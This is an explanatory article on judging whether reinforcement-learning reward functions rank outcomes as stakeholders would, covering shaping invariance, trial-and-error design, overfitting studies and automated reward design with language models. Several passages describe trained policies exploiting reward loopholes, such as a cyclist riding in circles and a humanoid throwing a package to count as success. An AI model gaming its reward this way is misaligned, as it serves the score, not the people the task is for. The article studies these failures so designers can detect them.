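# Judging whether a reward or utility function matches stakeholder interests: watching trained policies and formal evaluation

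## What is being judged, and against what

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour by acting and receiving a number, the reward, after each step. People write the rule that produces these numbers, or fit it to data, and the program then works towards whatever the rule scores highly, even if nobody wanted it. Planning and control software works similarly but tries to minimise a cost. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the rule ranks outcomes as its stakeholders would. Stakeholders are users, bystanders, operators, regulators and anyone else whose interests the rule should reflect. Getting their aims into the rule remains hard, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) still call it a central challenge in AI in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Judging an existing rule is a separate task and needs a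 few definitions.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

At each step the system is in some situation, or state, and takes an action that leads to the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions from start to end. For example, the software that drives a car is a policy, and a single journey is a trajectory. The same software produces different trajectories on different days because the traffic differs.

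A reward function R gives a number to each step, based on the state, the action and the state that follows. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return, G:

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + γ² R(s₃, a₃, s₄) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of rewards. The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best, so anyone judging a reward function has to judge it together with its discount factor. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of choosing between two loops, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a later reward of 2. The larger reward is the better choice only if γ is above 0.5. Knox also calculates that for driving software that acts every tenth of a second, with γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead keeps only a tenth of its value.

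A utility function is any rule that gives one number to a whole trajectory, and the return is the utility function that results from a reward function. To score a policy π, one averages over the trajectories that it produces from the task's starting states:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

Nobody can directly observe a policy's expected return, J, but the mean return over many runs estimates it without bias. Learning algorithms search for policies with a higher J.

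Other fields use different terms for these quantities. Engineers in planning and control minimise a cost, which is the reward or return with its sign reversed. Utility theorists use the term "utility", evolutionary algorithm researchers use "fitness", and optimisation researchers use "objective". Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compare these terms in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and note some small differences. For example, fitness may be the average over a few actual runs, whereas J is a true expectation. These differences don't affect how one would judge the function, so a test that works for rewards also works for costs.

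### A drive, a parked car and a crash

In an example from Knox's lecture, also used in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), a car can complete its drive safely, stay parked, or crash. Suppose a reward function gives these three trajectories returns of 10, 0 and −50. Stakeholders would presumably rank them in the same order, so the function does well on these three.

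Real policies, however, seldom produce one outcome for certain. They usually produce a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, while leaving the car parked returns 0, so the function ranks the risky policy higher. Muslimani and colleagues expect a human stakeholder to prefer leaving the car parked, and it is hard to disagree, since few people would ride in a car that crashes on one trip in ten. The function therefore misjudges the risk even though it ranks the three certain outcomes correctly.

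The important property of a reward function is how it orders trajectories and lotteries by expected return. Reward alignment is the degree to which this ordering matches the stakeholders' own. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) defines a human-aligned reward function as one that preserves a given preference ordering over trajectories. That definition leaves out lotteries, but the example of the car that crashes one time in ten is a good reason to include them.

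The comparison presupposes that people have such an ordering, which Knox states openly as an assumption. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out what it involves. A classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern gives four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the preferences do not run in a circle.
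- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: for any outcome that lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

A utility function whose expected value reproduces a person's preferences exists if and only if those preferences meet all four conditions. A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues add. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two histories must scale the strength of the preference between them by a factor that is the same for every pair of histories. A passenger who doesn't mind two hard brakings but minds a third breaks this condition, because the effect of one more braking depends on how many others the trip contains. A utility function over whole trips can express that preference,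 but a per-step reward can do so only if the state keeps count of the brakings.

### Why comparing the raw numbers is no test

Very different reward functions can give the same ordering. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ordering, and so, under certain conditions, does potential-based shaping. In this method, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the method in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and showed that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for tasks without a fixed end, it leaves the whole ordering of lotteries unchanged, provided that the lotteries share the same distribution of starting states.

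The table applies some such changes to the driving example, without discounting. The shaping column assumes a potential of 20 at the start and 0 at every end state.

| Outcome | Original return | All rewards × 100 | Potential-based shaping | Crash lowered to −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive succeeds | 10 | 1,000 | −10 | 10 |
| 90% success, 10% crash | 4 | 400 | −16 | −1 |
| Car stays parked | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
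| Drive crashes | −50 | −5,000 | −70 | −100 |

The ordering is the same in the first three columns of numbers, although a successful drive scores 10 in one, 1,000 in another and −10 in the third. The last column differs from the original only in its values for the crash and the gamble, but it puts the gamble below the parked car, as the stakeholder wanted. The rescaled function is therefore closer to the original than the last one is, although comparing the raw numbers would suggest the opposite.

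For shaping to leave the best policy unchanged in a task that ends, the potential has to be zero at the end states, as Klassen (2016) notes for the undiscounted case in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. If the parked car's episode is cut off with the potential still at 20, shaping leaves its return at 0 but lowers the successful drive's return to −10, so parking becomes the best option. Adding a constant to every step is riskier still. Knox points out that it is safe only where all trajectories have the same length. If the car gets an extra point per step, and the drive takes 100 steps while the parked car waits for 200, parking returns 200 and arriving returns 110.

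Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that complete knowledge of someone's ordering of lotteries over trajectories determines a reward function only up to three kinds of change: positive rescaling, potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and arbitrary changes to the rewards for steps the system can never reach. So even perfect information about the stakeholders does not identify a single correct reward function to compare a candidate with.

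### Three questions that practice mixes up

People who say that a reward function "works" may mean that it ranks outcomes as the stakeholders do, that the algorithm found a policy with a high expected return, or that training was fast. Only the first concerns alignment, and neither of the others shows that the reward function is aligned.

A trained car that crashes often may have learned from a reward function that tolerates crashes, or the optimisation may have failed. In the example, a policy with an average return of −30 scored lower than a car that never moved, so the algorithm is at fault. When the average return was 4, the car scored higher than if it had stayed parked, despite crashing every tenth trip, so the problem is the reward function. Telling these cases apart requires the return, but Knox and colleagues found that driving papers mostly reported other measures of performance,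 which hid the source of the collisions.

Trying to speed up learning causes a subtler confusion. Most of the value of a drive comes at its end, so a learner rewarded only there has little to guide it. Designers may therefore use reward shaping, which is extra reward that guides learning but does not itself measure a desired outcome. This extra reward can change which behaviour scores best. In Klassen's example, a bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. Adding 3 points for every step in the right direction makes riding in circles score higher than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm had encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for heading towards the goal and not penalised for heading away. It circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

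The size of a crash penalty raises the same issue. Knox and colleagues argue that the true reward function is part of the statement of the task, so it should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They accept that a harsh penalty can teach an unskilled policy never to move, but they suggest keeping the true penalty fixed and using a separate, temporary shaping reward to phase it in. That seems right, because softening the penalty itself may speed up learning but can make the reward function rank policies incorrectly.

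### The gap that Knox and colleagues described

Knox and colleagues asked in 2021 how to judge whether one utility function is better or worse than another for a given set of stakeholders, and by how much. They reported finding no research on how to measure how well a utility function conforms to stakeholders' interests, and no formal documentation of how practitioners usually evaluate one.

Judging how badly a function is misaligned is the demanding part. Suppose a rival function scores the successful drive at 10, the parked car at 0 and the crash at 3. Both functions are wrong. The original ranks a car with a 10% chance of crashing above a parked one, and the rival ranks even a car that is certain to crash above a parked one. Most people would call the rival worse, but labelling both "misaligned" would not show that difference, and real candidates differ in less obvious ways.

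Knox and colleagues report that practitioners instead trained policies on the candidate functions, judged the behaviour subjectively, and considered how the function might have contributed to anything they disliked. This practice varied considerably between designers, and nobody had turned it into a specific process or examined it carefully. Knox and colleagues call their description anecdotal, and not finding a measure does not show that none exists. The description does fit the teaching literature, though. In the standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, Knox and colleagues counted only four paragraphs on designing a reward without a known performance measure. They offered eight checks as a first step and left more comprehensive methods to future work.

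Later writing by some of the same people suggests that progress has been slow. A slide on designing aligned rewards in Knox's lecture reads "There are no best practices!", followed by "Well, not yet." In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues were still asking how anyone can know that a reward function is correctly specified, although they also proposed a measure. In 2026, Shi and Knox described trial and error as common even among experts, based on two studies from 2023.

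### Why stakeholders make the question harder

Assigning a single number to each outcome is easy in the driving example because the three outcomes differ so much. An actual trip has many attributes that people care about. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to find all of these attributes, express each as a quantity and combine them into one number.

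Even a simple attribute can be hard to measure well. If progress is measured as the share of the route completed, a service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the one that cancels. Obeying the law is no easier to measure, since penalties include fines, hours lost to courts and sometimes prison time.

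Different units also make the attributes hard to combine. The usual method is a weighted sum. Shi and Knox observe that scaling all the weights equally changes nothing, so only their relative sizes matter, which leaves n − 1 trade-offs to settle among n attributes. Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit and point to the US Department of Transportation, which in 2020 valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. At that rate, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. However, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (2024)* argues that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. For example, if someone holds that no saving in travel time can be weighed against a pedestrian's life, a weighted sum misstates that view whatever the weights.

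The stakeholders include passengers, taxi firms, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, residents along the road, and society at large. How much each one's interests count will differ between manufacturers and regions, and even between settings for the same car. The weight on fuel use should also change when fuel prices rise. Knox and colleagues suggest that a designer can handle these differences by writing either a separate function for each context or one function that takes the context as an input. Either way, a finding that a function is aligned holds for particular people in a particular setting, and where those people disagree, someone has to decide whose ordering to test against.

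## Training a policy and watching it: the usual check

Because judging a reward function directly is so hard, designers usually train a policy on it and judge the policy instead. This is the rollout method, and it normally runs as a loop:

1. The designer writes a reward function, typically a weighted sum of a few attributes.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on it.
3. The designer watches the policy run, or scores it with a task metric, which is a separate measure of success such as the share of trips completed.
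4. If something looks wrong, the designer works out which part of the function may have encouraged it, changes a weight or adds a term, and trains again.

The loop stops when the behaviour looks good enough. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design. A footnote in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a humorous name for it, "graduate student descent", a play on gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

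### How common the loop is, and how well it works

The evidence that this is the norm comes from small but consistent samples. Knox and colleagues learned by correspondence how the reward functions in eight driving papers were designed. Each began as a weighted sum, and its weights or attributes were then adjusted by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites the same survey as finding that 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal.

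Booth and colleagues also observed 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning while they designed a reward. Each had an hour to train an agent to spend as many steps as possible not hungry in a small grid world. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, but 53% submitted one whose best policy was not the intended behaviour.

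The failures depended on the layout. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted functions worked, but only 47% worked when food and water were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 point for each step on which the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and 0.5 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, the agent earned the most reward by staying at the water and going hungry. The layout changed at random with each new agent, so someone who trained four agents had about a one-in-five chance of never seeing the opposite-corner layout. Bad luck can therefore explain only some of the failures. Booth and colleagues mainly blame the way participants chose rewards, since 83% ranked how good each situation was and set the rewards to match, and few considered the total reward over a whole episode.

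### Loopholes, forgotten attributes and how to confirm them

The loop's one great strength is that it reveals problems nobody thought to test for. A designer working on paper can check only the outcomes that come to mind, whereas a learning algorithm searches for anything that scores well. For example, a driving reward that counts progress but leaves out the passengers' experience does not penalise harsh acceleration, and the omission becomes obvious on the first ride. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe how rewarding the mean speed of traffic can lead vehicles to block a motorway's on-ramps.

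In a less dramatic case, from one of the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, a racing car took poor lines through the track because its reward encouraged it to stay in the centre. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, and suggest that trial and error had already removed them. That is plausible, but most of those reward functions still failed simple tests on paper, which shows the limits of watching trained policies.

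When a trained policy behaves badly, the cause may be the reward function or a failure in training. Knox and colleagues propose a more rigorous check, in which the evaluator makes the smallest edit that removes the bad behaviour from a trajectory, then calculates the return of both versions. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole.

In Klassen's bicycle example, the cyclist loses 1 point per step, gains 3 for each step towards the goal and earns 100 for reaching it. Suppose the cyclist rides one circle on the way to the goal. The direct part takes 20 steps, all towards the goal, and the circle takes ten, five towards the goal and five away from it.

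- Edited trajectory, without the circle: 20 × (3 − 1) + 100 = 140
- Observed trajectory, with the circle: 140 + 5 × (3 − 1) − 5 × 1 = 145

The circle is worth 5 points, so the function encourages it. If the edited trajectory had scored higher, the designer would have had to look for the fault in the training. The comparison requires only the rewards along the two trajectories, with no further training. However, the edited trajectory must be physically possible. For example, the comparison is invalid if the designer removes hard braking from a drive and the car would then have hit a pedestrian.

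Once a designer has found a flaw, Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. The designer may use it to design a separate shaping reward, or may change the reward function itself, but only to reflect something the observed behaviour has taught them about what they want. Knox and colleagues object to adjusting the function merely because the current algorithm then does better, since the result may suit only that algorithm.

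Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard the manual loop as slow, ad hoc and dependent on expertise that many specialists in other fields lack. Their alternative starts with the designer's flawed reward function and a reference policy, such as one already in use. People compare trajectories from the newly trained policy with those from the reference policy, and a neural network learns a correction to add to the reward. The method pushes the correction towards zero where people agree with the original function. Where they disagree, it is biased towards lowering the reward for the rejected trajectory, on the assumption that designers usually err by rewarding too much. On a set of benchmarks built to provoke such errors, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

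### Handing the loop to language models

Eureka automates the whole loop. It gives GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as Python programs. Eureka trains a policy on each and uses the benchmark's task metric to pick the best. It then gives GPT-4 the winning program, with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions. After five rounds, the rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

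But the same metric was used to pick the winners and to measure their success, so this result can't show whether the metric was right. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may not match what people intend. In a further test, a person described in words how a humanoid's running should improve, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. Twenty people then compared videos of the old and new policies, shown in random order. A large majority preferred the new policy, even though it ran slightly slower.

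In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object to relying on a task metric, because anyone who can write a good one could arguably write a good reward function just as easily. The objection is strong for driving but weaker for a task like plugging in a charger, where success is easy to detect yet gives a learner little guidance along the way. People instead compare pairs of 30-to-40-second videos and pick the better policy. The Elo system, which rates chess players from their wins and losses, turns these choices into a score for each reward function. The evaluators also tick boxes for what they liked and disliked, and the language model uses this feedback in its next revision.

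*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human viewers with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Its system, RDA, splits an instruction into subtasks. For each trained policy, the model scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. RDA selects the reward with the best average score and uses the explanations to revise it.

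One of their tasks shows why the success rate is not enough. A humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Under Eureka's reward, it threw the package to the target, which counted as a success. Under one of RDA's own early rewards, it leaned on the package with its torso, which achieved full success but scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. Later revisions raised that score to 0.68, against 0.28 for Eureka. However, GPT-5 guided the search and GPT-4.1 rated how well the policies followed the instruction. The scores therefore reflect agreement between two language models, and people might have judged the policies differently.

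### Six automated methods on the same tasks

Such systems are hard to compare because each came with its own models, tasks and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an October 2026 paper from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, rebuilt 14 published methods in one framework called BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design) and compared six of them on 21 tasks. The tasks came from four suites: Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies), Meta-World (a robot arm handling objects), Assistax (a robot caring for a patient) and HumanoidBench (a walking and crawling humanoid). Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight, except for one method that trained a single policy per round.

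REvolve scored highest on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. No other method consistently outperformed the rest. The researchers ran an automated version of REvolve that replaced its human judges with benchmark measures, so these scores don't show that human judging works.

They also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, by switching each one on in whichever of three methods it applied to. Only four clearly helped:

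- judging each policy at the point in training where its return under its own reward was highest
- giving the language model its feedback in summarised form
- ranking the candidates by task success
- keeping four turns of history in the prompt

The other 26 had small or inconclusive effects, and many were the researchers' own ideas. Putting reward-design tips in the prompt made no clear difference, and neither did asking the vision-language model to judge a policy more than once. After a short search, the researchers added five simple choices to RDA to make two new methods, which ranked first and second overall. The top method picks rewards by benchmark measures, and the other picks them by a vision-language model's rating.

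### What two people saw in 257 clips

All those rankings depend on benchmark scores, so the researchers checked whether high-scoring policies behaved as intended. Two of them rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They gave each clip up to five points for completion (how fully the robot did the task) and up to five for naturalness (how closely the way it did the task matched what they expected).

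The two raters agreed much more on completion than on naturalness. The rank correlation between their scores (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. These figures are rough because the raters had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness. Even for completion, they gave the same score to only 42% of the shared clips. Both had also co-written the study and knew its purpose, and a patient or nurse might have expected something quite different from a care robot.

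The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Suite | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

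*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* treats the low correlations on the last two suites as a sign that visual checks are unreliable. That interpretation fits the Assistax results, where people rated the policies well above their benchmark scores. The robot's arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target.

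On HumanoidBench, the raters scored policies lower than the benchmark did, and they seem to have been right. They gave the lowest naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings, always with high confidence. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The reward for walking multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort, none of which requires a normal gait.

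To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two policies. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. So the benchmark's reward was misaligned, and the low correlation on this suite counts in favour of the human viewers.

In one Assistax task, a robot that was meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Viewers could not see this force in the video, but the simulator recorded it, and a separate Assistax reward based on human preferences gave the policy a poor score.

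The researchers also compared Claude Opus 5's completion ratings with the benchmark scores. Human ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.23 on average, for both weak and strong policies. The model's ratings were as close as the human ones for weak policies, but differed by about 0.42 on average for high-scoring ones. A loop that relies on such a judge therefore gets a less useful signal as its policies improve. The model had also scored some clips in which the camera view hid the outcome, which people discovered only by inspecting the footage.

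### What a viewer can judge from video

Walking gaits are useful for testing how well viewers judge policies, because a computer can check the pattern of footfalls. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare their system's policies with those of rival methods on three gaits. People preferred ROOT's in 51% to 63% of pairs, not counting ties, though 51% is close to an even split. In two of the gaits, some rivals had more accurate footfalls. For a sideways crab-like crawl, the best rival was accurate 65% of the time and ROOT 48%. Sadikoglu and colleagues suggest that footfalls don't capture everything people look for in a gait. The viewers may also have failed to notice the wrong footfalls.

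Their model judges made a clearer mistake. Three vision-language models gave one rival's trotting policy an average of 3.94 out of 5, although its measured accuracy was 0%. Accuracy here is the product of scores for survival, speed, foot contact and smoothness, so the policy may have failed completely on only one of them, but even that is too serious a failure for a rating of nearly 4.

Video is therefore good evidence about large, visible events, such as whether a box arrived and whether the robot threw it there. Viewers can also recognise grossly unnatural movement, even when a benchmark rewards it. To judge forces, exact speeds and the order of footfalls, they also need measurements from the simulator or from sensors. One viewer's opinion is weak evidence about style, and the opinions of two co-authors are not much stronger.

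A viewer who watches only a few runs can easily miss rare events. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the model judges saw three runs of each policy, with 20 frames per run. A car that crashes on one trip in ten would complete three trips without a crash 73% of the time (0.9³). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, a viewer would need to watch 29 trips, or 299 if the car crashed on one trip in a hundred. Most of the tasks also lasted 1,000 steps, so 20 frames showed only one step in 50, and a brief, violent contact could easily fall between them.

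Even with more footage, a video shows only what the trained policy did, while the reward function also ranks all the trajectories the policy avoided. The two driving functions, for example, differed only in scoring a crash at −50 or −100. On roads where a car can learn to drive safely, both could produce the same careful driver and identical-looking videos. But on an icy day with a 10% risk of crashing, only the second would favor leaving the car parked.

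## Telling a flawed reward function from a failed training run

A reward function may be right or wrong and the trained policy's behaviour good or bad, which makes four cases.

| | Policy behaves well | Policy behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| Function is aligned | Correct pass | False alarm: the training failed, and the designer may "repair" a sound function |
| Function is misaligned | False pass: the flaw exists but doesn't show | Correct alarm, though the visible fault may still come from the training |

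*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two errors that can arise when a reward function is judged by the policy it trains. A false alarm occurs when the function matches what the user wants but the algorithm fails to optimise it. A false pass can occur because many functions lead to the desired behaviour in any one environment, and only a few of them match the user's preferences. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, while the function ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A until something makes A unreachable, then goes to C, the place the user likes least. With ten places, 362,880 orderings put the right one first, so watching the agent go there can't show which one the function uses.

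A little randomness in the outcome of moves can also reveal a difference between reward functions. Gleave and colleagues built two reward functions, Path and Cliff, for a grid of nine squares. If every move succeeds, both have the same best route, along the middle row. If moves sometimes slip sideways, the best route under Cliff runs along the top row, where the agent takes a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a fall with a penalty of 4.

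The choice of policy matters too. In a maze where a moving point had to get round a wall, Gleave and colleagues learned two reward functions with a method that trains a policy alongside the function. These companion policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 on the true reward, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward itself (−5.2). New policies trained on the two finished functions scored −27.3 and −30.7, so watching only the companion policies would have made both functions look acceptable. EPIC, a distance between reward functions that doesn't depend on training, also put both functions far from the true one, so the fault was probably in the functions rather than in the training.

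### Functions that suit only one learning setup

Trial and error makes both mistakes more likely. A designer who keeps changing a reward function until one algorithm does well may end up with one that suits that algorithm and few others. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

Their definition uses a task metric, M, and the idea of a learning context, which is an algorithm with its settings and environment. Write E[M | r, D] for the average metric of policies trained on the function r in contexts drawn from D. A function r₁ is overfit to a few contexts D₁, out of a wider range D, if there is some other function r₂ for which:

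E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

So r₁ does better where the designer tested it and worse in general. The definition doesn't involve alignment, so even a perfectly aligned function can be overfit if a less faithful one trains better across the wider range.

Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in Hungry-Thirsty, the small grid world with food and water that their 30 participants also worked on. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps without hunger. Each candidate reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

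In the first experiment, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions with Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state. They varied the discount factor γ and the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the estimates. They trained ten agents per function and setting, and summed the task metric over 2,000 training episodes.

The second experiment compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Training these took 3 to 11 minutes per agent, so the researchers used only 107 reward functions. Participants had written all of them, and the best policy under each was the correct one in the easy layouts.

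Booth and colleagues then ranked the functions by task metric in each context and compared the rankings.

| Functions | Contexts compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
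| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

These are Kendall correlations, which measure how often two rankings order a pair the same way. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.07 means that the two contexts agreed on the better of two functions about 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even the highest value, 0.25, means agreement on about 63% of pairs.

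The figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Averages over ten runs are noisy, and noise alone pulls a correlation towards zero. Changing γ can also change which behaviour is best, so the first three rows reflect changes to the task as well as overfitting. Changing the learning rate doesn't affect which behaviour is best, and the correlation in that row is still only 0.11.

In the most extreme case, a reward function led to 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. That is about 46 steps per episode with DDQN and one every 47 episodes with A2C. The researchers had picked this function because the gap was so large, so some of it was bound to be luck. When they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank to about ninefold, which is still large enough to mislead a designer who tries only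 A2C.

Training on another of their functions gave a clear false alarm. The function gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other situation. Every episode has the same length, and the agent becomes thirsty after about one meal in ten whatever it does. Without discounting, the expected return is therefore about −200 + 0.99 × E[M], so the function ranks policies in the same order as the task metric. Over 1,000 further runs with γ = 0.8, the agents averaged 47 steps per episode without hunger. With γ = 0.99 they averaged six. A designer using γ = 0.99 would have seen an agent that hardly ate, and might well have rewritten a sound function.

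### What the 30 practitioners did

To check whether people overfit in practice, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every function the participants had tried during their hour, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant's final choice as overfit if one of that person's other functions beat it by a wide margin (20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes) with at least one of the algorithms.

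Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) met this criterion. One of them had tried a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031.

The criterion is looser than the formal definition because a large gap with a single algorithm was enough to meet it. The researchers also left out the participants' own algorithms and settings, with which the final choice may have done better. The 68% is therefore the share of participants who passed over a function that would have worked much better with another algorithm. That share is still high for a task that didn't require shaping. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task metric, yet 97% of the participants shaped their rewards.

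Misaligned functions were a separate problem, and the entry from a participant known as P25 shows how a sensible-looking function can go wrong. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both was worst. The numbers followed that order:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
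| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

As a ranking of single moments, this is reasonable. But the agent maximises the total, and to eat it has to walk. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, food and water are nine steps apart. A successful trip from the water and back earns roughly the following:

- Walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
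- Eating until thirst returns, which takes ten steps on average: 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65
- Walking back to the water, hungry and thirsty: 9 × (−1) = −9

The trip earns 2.35 points in 28 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 points in the same time. Most trips would earn less than this one, because the chance of becoming thirsty before reaching the food is 61%. The best policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat, as Booth and colleagues report. If the food were only three steps away, the two plans would earn almost the same.

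The agent stays at the water because it earns a positive reward there and a penalty on the way back. The participant whose 0.5-point reward caused this described this exact problem aloud but still submitted the function. Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards add up.

All of this evidence comes from one small grid world in which participants chose four numbers. They were mostly students working against the clock, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often professional designers make such mistakes. Booth and colleagues also had a task metric that was correct by definition. Nobody has one for driving, and without it their method can't show whether a function is overfit. P25's error isn't specific to the grid, though, since any designer who scores moments one at a time can make it.

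### Finding out which one is at fault

The simplest precaution is to train several times with each of several algorithms, since chance affects every run. If one algorithm produces good behaviour and another doesn't, the second has probably failed to optimise the function. If they all learn the same bad behaviour, and it earns a higher return than the intended behaviour would, the function is at fault. If each learns a different bad behaviour, the designer can't tell whether the function or the training is at fault without comparing the returns.

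In a small enough environment, a designer can calculate the best policy instead of training one. Booth and colleagues did this to judge their participants' reward functions. They used value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values stop changing. They calculated a policy for each submitted function and another for the plain task metric, then ran both for 100 episodes. A function was valid for a layout if its policy did as well as the metric's policy, and correct if it was valid in all 12 layouts.

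With this test, a failure can't be the fault of the training. The test works only if the computer can list every state, so a designer of driving software would need a toy version of the road. That version must keep the features that make a flawed reward function fail. Many of the bad reward functions would have passed on a toy grid where the food was always next to the water.

Stored trajectories can reveal a flawed reward function without another training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes an automated method, CARD, that keeps trajectories from earlier rounds. Before training on a new function, CARD checks whether the function ranks the successful trajectories above the failed ones. If it doesn't, the function itself is flawed, and more training won't fix it.

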